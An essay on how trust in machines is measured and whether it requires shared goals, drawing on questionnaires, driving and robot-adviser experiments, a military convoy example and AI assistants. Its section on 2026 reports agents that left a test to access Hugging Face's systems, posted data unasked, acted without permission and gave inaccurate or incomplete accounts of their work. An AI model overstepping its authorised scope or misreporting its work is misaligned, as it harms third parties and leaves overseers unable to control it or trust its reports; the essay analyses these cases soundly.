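Hunt and colleagues depart from the definition when they describe how to measure trust. They treat predictability as the likelihood that a teammate with a given capability will succeed in a given context, and they move the comparison with the team's priorities to integrity. This version is clearer, because the soldier could take a low predictability score as a reason to expect failure, and a low integrity score as a reason to ask what the trucks are set to do if she hits a mine.

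## How trust is measured, and what experiments on shared goals have found

Researchers measure trust in machines with questionnaires, observations of behavior, or recordings of signals such as heart rate. All of these can miss a worry about what the machine is set to achieve. For example, a soldier can rate the trucks low on integrity only if someone asks her about it.

### What the questionnaires ask

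The shortest questionnaires have one question, such as how much you trust the system on a scale from 0 to 100. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of questionnaires on trust in automation, note that single-question measures are still quite common. A soldier who answers 60 may be thinking of the trucks' brakes, their manufacturer or what the trucks would do if she hit a mine, and researchers can't tell which from the number.

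Longer questionnaires are more informative. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used one in 2000, after asking people which words they associated with trust and distrust. Schaefer wrote one for robots in 2016. In 2017 Chancey and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's categories of performance, process and purpose. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire covers performance trust and moral trust.

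| Questionnaire | What it covers | Does any item ask about goals or intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Trust and distrust | One mentions the system's intent, together with its actions and outputs |
| Schaefer | How the robot behaves and how well it works | One asks whether it meets the needs of the mission |
| Chancey and colleagues | Performance, process and purpose | No, because the purpose items ask about faith in the system |
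| Malle and Ullman | Reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics | Only indirectly, through sincerity and ethics |

Someone who is suspicious of a truck's "intent, action, or outputs" may think its designers didn't have her interests in mind, or may only think its sensors are bad. The purpose items in the Chancey questionnaire are even worse at separating these two concerns. In one, for instance, respondents say whether they would believe the system's advice without knowing that it was right. A soldier could say yes because she thinks the route planner is excellent, and have no idea whom it was meant to benefit. Sincerity ratings don't necessarily show shared goals either, since a crew could reasonably rate the trucks as sincere because they had accurately signaled that they would drive past a wreck.

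People who score high on one trust questionnaire don't necessarily score high on another. In four flight-simulator experiments, 129 students worked with an imperfect alarm system and filled in both the Jian and the Chancey questionnaires. Their scores on the two were only weakly related, and their answers to Jian's distrust items didn't predict their Chancey scores for performance, process or purpose.

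The National Academies committee thinks distrust may be a separate state and not just a low level of trust. It notes that people may mistrust a system because it performs badly or because they suspect that someone has hacked it. A soldier might be highly confident in a truck's driving but strongly suspect that it has been hacked to drive to the enemy's depot. A single scale from distrust to trust would place her somewhere in the middle.

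### What a good questionnaire can still miss

Researchers usually check a questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning whether people answer related questions in a similar way, with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Razin and Feigh recommend a value above 0.7 for an experimental questionnaire and above 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95 or even 0.9, because questions with a very high value may be redundant. Ten questions about a truck's brakes, for example, would be highly consistent but would measure only confidence in the brakes.

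Razin and Feigh match up the terms used in the best-validated questionnaires and combine results from experiments that used those questionnaires. They conclude that researchers in separate fields are converging on a single model of how people think about trust in machines. A shared model would make results easier to compare, which has been difficult because many researchers have invented their own questionnaires. But the model can cover only what the questionnaires measure, so if few of them include questions about whose goals a machine serves, their agreement is weak evidence that people don't care about this.

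In their own definition, trust is a state in which the trustee has power over some of the trustor's goals and the trustor believes she couldn't achieve a better net outcome alone. They deliberately leave open whether this state is an attitude, a belief, confidence or something else. Unlike the CSET definition, theirs specifies whose goals are at stake, but it omits what the trustee is trying to do. The ambushers' plan depends on the trucks stopping at a felled tree, so the trucks have power over one of the ambushers' goals. If the ambushers have no better way to stop the convoy, they trust the trucks under this definition.

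### What people do, and how their bodies react

Researchers can also watch how people use a system. Two common measures are compliance, or acting when the system issues a warning or recommendation, and reliance, or not intervening when it reports no problem. The National Academies' committee accepts that these may suit narrow tasks with well-defined roles, but says they miss cooperation. If a crew slows down under fire so that a stuck follower truck can catch up, they have cooperated at some risk to themselves, but a count of how often they overrode the trucks wouldn't record it.

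The trust people report in a system often differs from the trust they show in their behavior. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on human-like agents, cites a 2019 study in which participants reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but the trust they showed in its advice during the task didn't always match.

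Physiological measures could allow researchers to assess trust without self-report. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, review several, including brain activity, sweat gland activity, pupil size and where people look. One proposal is that people who trust an agent more will show a smaller rise in heart rate when it is involved in an accident. This might work in a driving simulator, but the heart rate of a soldier leading a convoy through an ambush would rise for many reasons other than low trust.

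Webb and Hunt also describe an experiment on movement in which 22 participants each worked with two mobile robots in a test area of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the experimenters interrupted communications with the robots. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," complaining that the robot hadn't come to help.

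The experimenters had cut the connection, so the robot hadn't abandoned anyone to pursue another goal, but the participant still described the incident as a failure to help. Sensors could detect that the person and the robot had stopped moving in step, but they couldn't show whether the person blamed a broken link or thought the robot had other priorities, so researchers would have to ask.

### Cars that share the driver's priorities

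A few experiments have varied a machine's goals. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, Verberne, Ham and Midden gave 61 people descriptions of three adaptive cruise control systems, which help a driver control a car's speed. Participants first ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed by importance. Half then read about systems that shared their priorities, and half about systems that ranked them in reverse.

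The systems also differed in what they did. One only told the driver when to accelerate or brake, another accelerated and braked while explaining its actions, and the third accelerated and braked without explanation. Every participant rated all three systems on seven statements based on the Jian questionnaire.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave systems that shared their ranking an average trustworthiness rating of 4.40, compared with 3.95 for the others. Goal sharing accounted for about 6 percent of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.06). The result was significant at the 5 percent level only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence was stronger for acceptability, which averaged 0.58 with shared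 goals and −0.10 without them on a scale from −2 to 2 (partial eta squared = 0.12).

The effect of what the system did on ratings of trustworthiness had a partial eta squared of 0.30, five times that of goal sharing. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each participant rated all three kinds of system but read about only one kind of goal, and comparing each person's ratings with one another removes much of the variation between individuals. In rating points, the gap between the most and least trusted kinds of system was 1.13, about two and a half times the gap of 0.45 due to goals.

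The larger effect was not due to performance either, since nobody had told participants that one system was more reliable than another. They gave the highest ratings to the system that left the driving to them. This is a little odd if trust requires vulnerability, because they would have been least exposed to that system's mistakes. They may have been rating how comfortable they would feel with each system.

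The experiment partly repeated one that the same researchers published in 2012, which also found that shared goals increased trust. The goals in the earlier experiment included safety, so participants may simply have preferred cars that put safety first to cars that put it last. The later experiment left safety out, which removed this explanation.

In another experiment, 111 people used a driving simulator with a virtual driver. In *Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015), Verberne and his colleagues report that people trusted the driver more if it resembled them, both before and after they experienced its driving. The similar driver had a face like the participant's, copied the participant's head movements, and shared the participant's driving goals. Because all three changed together, the experiment can't show how much the shared goals contributed to trust.

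### Agents with similar values

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) studied values, which may differ even when two parties share a goal. Each of their 89 participants worked with five software agents that gave advice on entering a building to save a hostage. A participant and an agent could share the goal of getting the hostage out alive but differ on how much risk to take.

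Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they rated as closer to their own. The researchers had designed the agents to differ in their similarity to each participant, but this result compares two sets of ratings by the same people. Someone who liked an agent's advice might have decided afterwards that its values resembled hers. The experiment is still more relevant to a team than a description of a cruise control system, because participants saw the agents' recommendations.

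In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) built an adviser that learned its user's priorities. In their task, a person searches a town for armed attackers. At each site, the adviser recommends either entering at once or sending for an armoured robot, which protects the person but takes time to arrive. The goal is to finish quickly with as little injury as possible, but people who share that goal can weigh speed and safety differently.

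The researchers first simulated the task. Suppose someone gives health a weight of *w* and time a weight of 1 − *w*. In the simulation, meeting an attacker without protection costs 10 units of health, and using the robot costs 10 units of time. If the chance of an attacker is *p*, going in without protection has an expected cost of 10*wp*, and using the robot costs 10(1 − *w*). The person should therefore want the robot if

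w > 1 / (1 + p)

If the probability of an attacker, *p*, is 0.3, using the robot is the better choice only for people who put a weight above about 0.77 on health. That threshold falls to about 0.59 if *p* is 0.7. An adviser that weighs health and time equally would recommend going in without the robot unless an attacker was certain to be there. Its advice would therefore conflict with the preferences of only very cautious people when the risk was low, but with those of moderately cautious people too when the risk was high. This helps explain why mismatched priorities reduced trust in the simulation mainly at high risk.

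The simulation can't show that people care about such a mismatch, because the researchers assumed that they do. The simulated person's trust rose whenever the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by that person's own weights, and fell otherwise.

Trust could be low even when the person and the adviser had the same priorities, if both were extremely cautious. The adviser chose what was best on average, but the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. With a 30 percent chance of an attacker, the robot is unnecessary seven times out of ten, and the adviser looks overcautious each time. A crew that asked for very careful trucks might likewise lose trust in them after a dozen needless stops.

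### Adopting a person's priorities

Bhat and colleagues then tried the task with 24 students. Each completed three missions of 40 sites, with attackers at 23 of them, and worked with a different version of the adviser each time. One version assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices and used them to predict behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The adaptive version also estimated the student's priorities, and then adopted them. Students didn't know which version they had.

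| Average result | Assumed the same priorities | Learned priorities but kept its own | Adopted the student's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust reported after each site, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Muir's trust questionnaire, from 0 to 100 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust were large. The reported statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.38 for average trust, although this isn't directly comparable with the 0.06 in the cruise control study because every student in this experiment tried every version. Team performance did not differ significantly between versions, even though the score used each student's own weights for health and time.

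The experiment can't show whether the students trusted the adaptive adviser for its goals or for its performance, because in this task a recommendation is good only relative to somebody's priorities. The students thought they performed better with it. A defender of the CSET definition could say that they had become more confident in the reliability of its conclusions, since it more often recommended what they thought was right.

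Students agreed with seven more recommendations per mission when the adviser was adaptive, but this doesn't necessarily show that they relied on it more. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same whatever the adviser recommended. The adaptive version learned what they would do and recommended it, which would raise agreement even if reliance stayed the same.

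*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments from the same project, with 54 participants in total. Adapting to each person's priorities increased trust when the adviser began without a good estimate of people's priorities. When it began with such an estimate, based on data from earlier participants, adapting brought no apparent benefit to trust.

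Priorities may still have mattered in the first experiment. If most people want roughly the same thing, an adviser that starts from the average will already suit most of them. Bhat and colleagues note that people in general tend to care more about saving health in this task. Soldiers who lead the convoy probably agree even more strongly about wanting to get home, so the Army might be able to build that goal into the trucks' settings without learning much about each soldier. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence because Bhat and colleagues describe the one with 54 participants as an extension of the study with 24.

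### Does performance matter more?

Two meta-analyses are often cited to support the view that trust in machines is mainly about performance. Hancock and colleagues combined studies of trust in robots in 2011, and Kaplan and colleagues did the same for AI in 2021. Both sorted the influences on trust into those from the person, the technology and the environment. Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The National Academies' committee notes that Kaplan and colleagues also found an AI system's reputation to be important. A reputation may be for competence, but people can also be known for putting their own interests first.

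Performance also matters a good deal in individual experiments. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) reports that the quality of an agent's advice affected trust more than its type of voice did. But an adviser can give bad advice because it lacks ability or because it serves someone else, and a lower trust rating doesn't show which explanation participants had in mind.

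Sometimes researchers leave goals out because they think machines have none. In *Trust in Online Technology* (2009), Detweiler and Broekens propose a formula for how much trust someone needs before depending on another person:

T = G(1 − C)((1 − A) + (1 − B)) − P

*G* is the importance of the goal, *C* is how much control the truster seems to have, *A* and *B* are the other person's perceived ability and benevolence, and *P* is the truster's general readiness to trust. Suppose *G* is 1, *C* and *P* are zero, and a stranger has an ability of 0.9 but a benevolence of only 0.2. Depending on the stranger requires 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.9 units of trust. Detweiler and Broekens drop benevolence for technology because a machine has no intentions or willingness, so depending on software with the same ability requires only 0.1 units.

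They tested the machine version, which leaves out benevolence, with a website for a fictitious software agent that would invest people's money. This was a poor choice of test, because a sensible investor wants to know whether the software is good at choosing investments and also whether the company behind it earns more by choosing bad ones.

Of roughly 80 people who visited the site, 26 completed the survey. Trust had a correlation of 0.61 with perceived ability and −0.68 with perceived risk. The experimenters also tried to change perceived ability by attributing a graph of past performance either to a verified source or to the software itself, but they found no significant effect. More than half of the participants looked at the main page for less than a minute, so they may not have noticed the attribution. The study shows that people who thought the software was capable also tended to trust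 it, but not that perceived ability caused the trust. It couldn't compare ability with benevolence because it didn't measure benevolence.

A factor can also look weak because it hardly varies. Suppose people's trust in a machine rises steadily by five points as its reliability goes from 50 to 100 percent, and by another three points if it shares their goal. A researcher surveys people whose machines are spread evenly over that range of reliability, and 95 percent of the machines share their users' goals. Shared goals would account for about 17 percent of the variation in trust that the two factors produce. If only half of the machines shared their users' goals, the figure would be about 52 percent, even though people would care about goals just as much.

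Experiments that deliberately vary goals avoid this problem, but Hancock and Kaplan probably found few to include, since the committee observed that most of the literature assumes shared goals. Their results are therefore good evidence that performance matters, but they do little to show that goals don't. Goals may still matter less in most everyday uses of machines, because people usually buy machines that do what they want.

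Good performance may also stop people from thinking about a machine's goals. According to the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, Knee and Schryver warned in a 1996 paper that consistent, reliable performance could encourage "blind reliance", in which people accept what a machine does without questioning its intent or motives. If they are right, trust will seem to depend entirely on performance as long as the machine works well.

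### Experiments with language models

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between people's trust in artificial agents and their trust in other people. The statistical support for there being no difference was strong for trust shown in behaviour but ambiguous for the trust that people reported. The finding bears on whether conversational agents need a different account of trust because they can talk about what they are trying to do.

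This makes it more plausible that findings about people's goals also apply to machines, but equal levels of trust can have different causes. A traveller may follow a stranger's directions because the stranger seems kind, and follow an assistant's just as readily because the assistant is usually right.

*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) examines values directly, but without human participants. The researchers gave language-model agents different values, had them converse, and asked them to rate each other on trust and closeness. Agents with more similar values tended to give each other higher ratings. This pattern held in each language and dialogue task the researchers tried.

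Language models learn from text by people, who often write about trusting those who share their values. The agents could therefore reproduce this pattern even though they have nothing to lose if another agent lets them down. The simulation may help researchers choose which values to vary in a study with people, but it is weak evidence of how a soldier would respond to a truck.

### Saying that a goal is shared

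In the cruise control experiment, people rated systems from descriptions alone, without using them, and gave higher ratings to those said to share their priorities. The ratings can therefore show that a claim about shared goals increases trust, but not that the claim must be true to have this effect.

Claims about a machine's motives may also affect how much people trust it. In 2023 Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had none. Webb and Hunt cite the experiment as evidence that information given in advance can change how trustworthy, empathetic and capable a system seems. They recommend giving people such information before a mission, mainly about how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. A manufacturer could use the same technique to reassure soldiers with false claims.

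Researchers in this area have been open about their interest in persuasion. In a magazine article about their work, Verberne, Ham and Midden suggest that self-driving cars could use similarity to gain people's trust and "persuade them to hand over the steering wheel". That could save lives if the cars drive better than people do. But a car can display a driver's priorities on a screen without following them, and the driver may not find out until the priorities conflict.

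An experiment on trust in shared goals would have to vary what people hear about a machine's goals separately from the goals it actually pursues. Experimenters could tell half the crews that their trucks would put crew safety first, and give half of each group trucks that actually did. If trust before the run depended only on the announcement, and a staged breakdown then surprised the crews for whom the announcement was false, the experimenters would have shown how easily trust in a shared goal can be misplaced.

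### Enough trust for the task

Many researchers who work on human-robot teams study how to restore trust after a robot makes a mistake. Webb and Hunt instead build on a proposal by Hunt and colleagues to aim for trust that is just good enough for the task. The amount of trust needed can change within minutes. A team needs little trust in a robot that is mapping an apparently empty building, but if the robot finds a civilian inside, the team may need to trust it far more before letting it continue alone.

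A team whose trust is too low for the task can try to raise it, for instance with an explanation or a run of successful work. It can also take more control of the robot, so that it needs less trust. Webb and Hunt give the example of a robot that has to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian. They think the robot should ideally pass that decision to a person, because letting it decide alone would require too much trust. If people trust a robot too much, the team can lower their trust by warning them of its limits.

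People can make up for a mismatch in goals by taking control, as with the crew's order to stop. The proposal also discourages the assumption that more trust is always better, an assumption that suits manufacturers more than soldiers.

However, this requires knowing how much trust there is during a mission. Webb and Hunt reject questionnaires for this purpose because people would not want to be interrupted by one in a dangerous situation. They propose that each robot estimate how much its teammates trust it from evidence such as how closely they monitor it, how far away they stand and how often they override it. They treat frequent overrides as a sign that trust is falling, and few interventions combined with heavy reliance as a possible sign that it is high. If an injured crew could no longer reach the controls, they would stop overriding the trucks, and the trucks would record this as trust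 unless other evidence corrected the estimate.

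## When a system performs reliably but its goals differ from its user's

The trucks that drove past the wreck did what the Army had specified, which left the injured crew worse off. A machine can be reliable without sharing its user's goals, and the reverse is also possible.

### The four combinations

People can draw advice from the CSET definition of trust if they add the rule that trust should match what a system can do. No definition of trust implies by itself that anyone should do anything. In the table, a reliable truck is one that performs well at whatever goal the Army has set for it.

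| Trucks | Example | Advice under the CSET definition | Result for an injured crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, goals shared | Set to protect the crew, and detect nearly every wreck | Be confident | The trucks stop and shield them |
| Unreliable, goals shared | Set to protect the crew, but often miss a wreck | Be doubtful | The trucks may drive past by mistake |
| Reliable, goals not shared | Set to deliver the cargo, and nearly always do | Be confident | The trucks drive past as intended |
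| Unreliable, goals not shared | Set to deliver the cargo, but often stall | Be doubtful | A truck may stall nearby and give them cover |

The advice depends only on reliability, which is fine as long as the trucks are set to protect the crew. If reliable trucks are instead set to put delivery first, the same definition supports telling the crew to be confident if the "defined goals" are the Army's, but doubtful if they are the crew's own.

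Confidence in such trucks is still useful. A crew who know the trucks will drive on past a wreck can bring a second crewed vehicle to pick them up, but they could hardly plan around trucks that stopped at half of all wrecks. People can work well with a reliable machine that has different goals if they know those goals and don't depend on the machine for anything else.

### A machine with wider information

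Sometimes a machine only appears to have different goals from its user's. The National Academies' committee warned that people may distrust a capable AI system because it acts on information they lack, and an operator can mistake such actions for a sign that its goals differ.

Suppose a sergeant wants her convoy to arrive before dark, but the supply software sends it by a longer road because of a reported flood. On another day, the software diverts her fuel to a field hospital that is about to lose power. Both times, it acts against her immediate aim and has information she lacks. She would take the longer road herself if she saw the flood report, but she might still want the fuel even if she saw the hospital's fuel gauge. Only the second disagreement is about goals, since it would remain even if she had all the software's information.

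The CSET definition works well for the flood case, where the software's conclusion was right and the sergeant would be mistaken to lose confidence in it. But the conclusion about the fuel may be right for the brigade and wrong for her unit, and the definition doesn't specify which matters. The committee has a similar complaint about a 2020 proposal for standard criteria for trusting AI, which focused on whether a system's information is credible. It thinks this focus is less appropriate for logistics and resource management. Even if the sergeant finds every figure credible, she may still need to know which units are ahead of hers in the queue.

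The driver will often have to act before she can see the data. The committee therefore doesn't think explanations are enough, and wants people and AI systems to be able to direct one another. But if she can overrule the software to reject priorities she doesn't share, she can also overrule a good decision and drive into the flood. If nine in ten of its surprising decisions came from better information, overruling all of them would usually make things worse. To use this power well, she needs some idea of how often the software's goals differ from hers, which she may not be able to learn from its performance record.

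### A commander's goal and an operator's

Chiou and Jessica Lee would probably count the diverted fuel in the software's favour, because they want machines to put shared goals ahead of the operator's own. This is one of five criteria for a machine's "responsivity", its ability to anticipate what people need in varied situations and respond usefully. The other four are that the machine has the resources for its task or warns people in time if it doesn't, anticipates the needs of the person it works with, makes clear who is doing what, and keeps track of changes around it.

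Two of these criteria conflict at the wreck. A truck that anticipates people's needs should notice that the crew are hurt, but under the criterion on priorities, the commander explicitly takes precedence in a conflict.

This should earn the trust of the commander and the soldiers at the outpost, but it is less clear why the crew should trust the trucks. Chiou and Jessica Lee themselves write that trust depends partly on how a machine responds to "an individual's desires, intentions, and reasonings in the moment", and the trucks respond poorly to a soldier who is bleeding to death by the road and wants to live.

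The best argument for her trusting the trucks anyway is that she won't always be in the lead truck. Suppose two soldiers ride in it on each run while 40 wait at the outpost. Before she learns her assignment, she is 20 times as likely to be waiting for the ammunition as to be leading the convoy. She could sensibly prefer trucks that deliver it, and keep that preference when her turn comes to lead. But the argument works only if soldiers take turns, because someone who leads every convoy takes the risk for people who never take it for her.

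A "shared" goal can be one that only the commander holds but everyone in the unit has to obey. If the machine reported how well its actions fitted the shared goal, the operator would at least know that her own goal came second. Chiou and Jessica Lee plan to test their criteria with human participants, with support from the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI. The results would be more informative if commanders and operators rated the same machine separately.

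### Dogs and their handlers

People already trust animals that don't share their goals. A dog that searches for explosives usually does it for a toy or food and knows nothing about bombs, but its handler will walk where it has searched. In July 2026, Wood proposed that soldiers act as handlers of autonomous systems, using working dogs as the model.

He considers two other comparisons. Comparing machines to child soldiers makes them seem too unpredictable and brings in the wrongs of using children in war. Comparing a human-machine team to a centaur, half man and half horse, obscures the machine's ability to operate without the human. A dog can act alone and even disobey, but a handler can train it to do complex tasks reliably.

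Wood makes the comparison mainly because people's trust in animals comes more from familiarity than from understanding how they work. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood therefore wants handlers to take part in a system's training, try to trick or break it, and, after each deployment, help technicians find out what went wrong. In the field, the handler decides when to "take off the leash" and can refuse to use the system in a strike.

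One of his examples compares two Labradors, one trained for hunting and the other to help a visually impaired person. Both reliably fetch on command, but their priorities differ. The hunting dog runs straight at the object with little regard for obstacles, while the service dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. A blind person who compared only how often and how fast the dogs brought things back might well choose the hunting dog.

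Guide dogs also show how a person can trust a partner that has information she lacks. Trainers teach the dogs to disobey a command to cross the road when a car is coming. The owner can't see the car, but she can trust the dog's refusal because she knows the training was meant to protect her. Similarly, the sergeant could accept the software's detours if she knew that its designers had put her convoy's safety first.

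Wood admits that the comparison fails in several places. Networked machines can spread one mistake across many vehicles. A dog's mistake comes from momentary fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system's may come from bad or poisoned data and indicate a much larger fault. Attachment can also be a problem, as when a bomb disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software rather than the vehicle, so that they can sacrifice the vehicle. He also doubts that an AI system can be sincere in the way a dog can.

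Familiarity is a weaker basis for trust than Wood suggests. Like a performance record, it covers only the kinds of situation the handler has seen. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave somewhere new, and that familiarity may not make its behaviour predictable to handlers without some technical knowledge. His proposal to let handlers try to break the system is more useful, because they could stage the wreck and see how the system behaves.

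The explosives dog shows that well-founded trust doesn't always require a common goal. Its handler can tolerate the difference because the dog can do little to get its toy except search, beg or give a false alert, and the handler can train against false alerts and test for them. This matches the case in the earlier calculation where a mismatch did little harm. A machine that can find many ways to reach its goal gives its handler much less assurance.

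### Competence and alignment in AI assistants

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) discuss AI assistants that can carry out a long series of actions for someone, such as organising a birthday party, without instructions for each step. They argue that users' trust in an assistant is justified only if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with their values and interests. This requires developers with the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to align it with its users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the two parts of this trust competence trust and alignment trust.

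Their clearest example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who knows her tastes, but its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to her. Every booking may be valid and on time. Under the CSET definition, she could be confident in its ability to accomplish the defined goal of arranging a holiday, and she would have no reason to ask whether companies had paid to be favoured.

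The boundary between competence and alignment isn't always clear. Manzini and colleagues also describe a medical assistant that gives plausible but unsafe advice because its developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss illness. They treat this as accidental misalignment, but an engineer could just as well call it incompetence, since the advice is wrong by the developers' own standards. The CSET definition would cover this case as an unreliable conclusion. It doesn't cover the holiday assistant, because that assistant does what its developers want.

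Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers use "confidence" only for cases where people can't judge anyone's motives and depend on outside rules. A patient may know nothing about the doctor on duty but be confident in the hospital because of professional standards and the law. On this view, people dealing with someone who may have competing interests should look for guarantees instead of trusting them. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and oversight by third parties.

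The paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment of its own. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so their account applies to their own employer. They acknowledge that a developer's wish for profit may compete with its users' interests. In 2024, they wrote that the highly capable assistants they had in mind did not yet exist.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

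In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task went outside the test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Inc. Russia, the task was almost impossible, and OpenAI partly blamed the model's persistence in its report.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes milder cases, in which agents found information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The information was already public, but nobody had told the agents to post it. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing several such incidents, and paused training of its latest models hours later.

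Three days after that, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and was less likely to stop short when work got hard, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find.

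The press reported these findings from OpenAI's internal tests, but didn't report how often the model exceeded its limits. OpenAI did publish figures for earlier models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

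Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This result and OpenAI's can both be right because the tests differed. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected the newer model to stay within its limits in the institute's tests too.

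OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it came out on 17 November, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

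The day before the release, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that every major developer faces such risks. It has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, which is roughly the third-party oversight that Manzini and colleagues recommend. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The holiday assistant would pass that assessment because it does what its developers intend, but users also need to know whether those intentions suit them.

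### Limits on means, or a missing goal?

A defender of the CSET definition can argue that these agents failed at their goals, if the goals are defined properly. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to solve a test in a way that harmed Hugging Face. On this view, the real goal was to solve it within the test, so an agent that went outside failed. People often deal with each other this way. A client can hire a builder who doesn't care about her kitchen, as long as their contract keeps him off the neighbour's land.

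The definition also covers the complaint about honesty, because an agent's report on its own work is one of its conclusions. A model that leaves out what it did, or what went wrong, is therefore unreliable in Konaev and colleagues' sense. Engineers can also test limits, as OpenAI did when it measured how often its models exceeded their authorised target. Developers can write limits into their instructions too. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises advice to spell out the outcome and identify the decisions that need the user. Under the suggested instructions, the model may make reasonable, reversible assumptions but must check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

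A critic will reply that nobody can list all the limits in advance. Few people asking an agent to collect public documents would think to tell it not to post them elsewhere. General instructions cover more cases, but the agent has to apply them. Whether deleting a folder of old drafts is tidying or destruction depends on whether the user wants to keep them. To judge what is "reasonable", an agent needs an accurate representation of what she cares about, including things she never mentioned. The defender's limits therefore depend on the user's goals after all. Roff and Danks raise a similar worry about weapons whose preferences soldiers have to discover in battle.

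The critic can add that greater ability may come with less restraint. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks, so a user who judged it by the tasks it completed would have trusted it more even as it became less safe to leave unsupervised. The defender can correctly answer that it was worse at finishing tasks within their limits, but users often see only the finished task.

The defender has the better case on the agents of 2026. The main problem was that agents used means nobody had authorised, and their developers objected as soon as they found out. A definition that counts limits as part of the goal correctly classifies such agents as unreliable, even if no list of limits is ever complete. The holiday assistant is a harder case for the definition. It stays within every limit its developers set, because they wrote both the limits and the goal. More limits would help the user only if somebody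 wrote them on her behalf.
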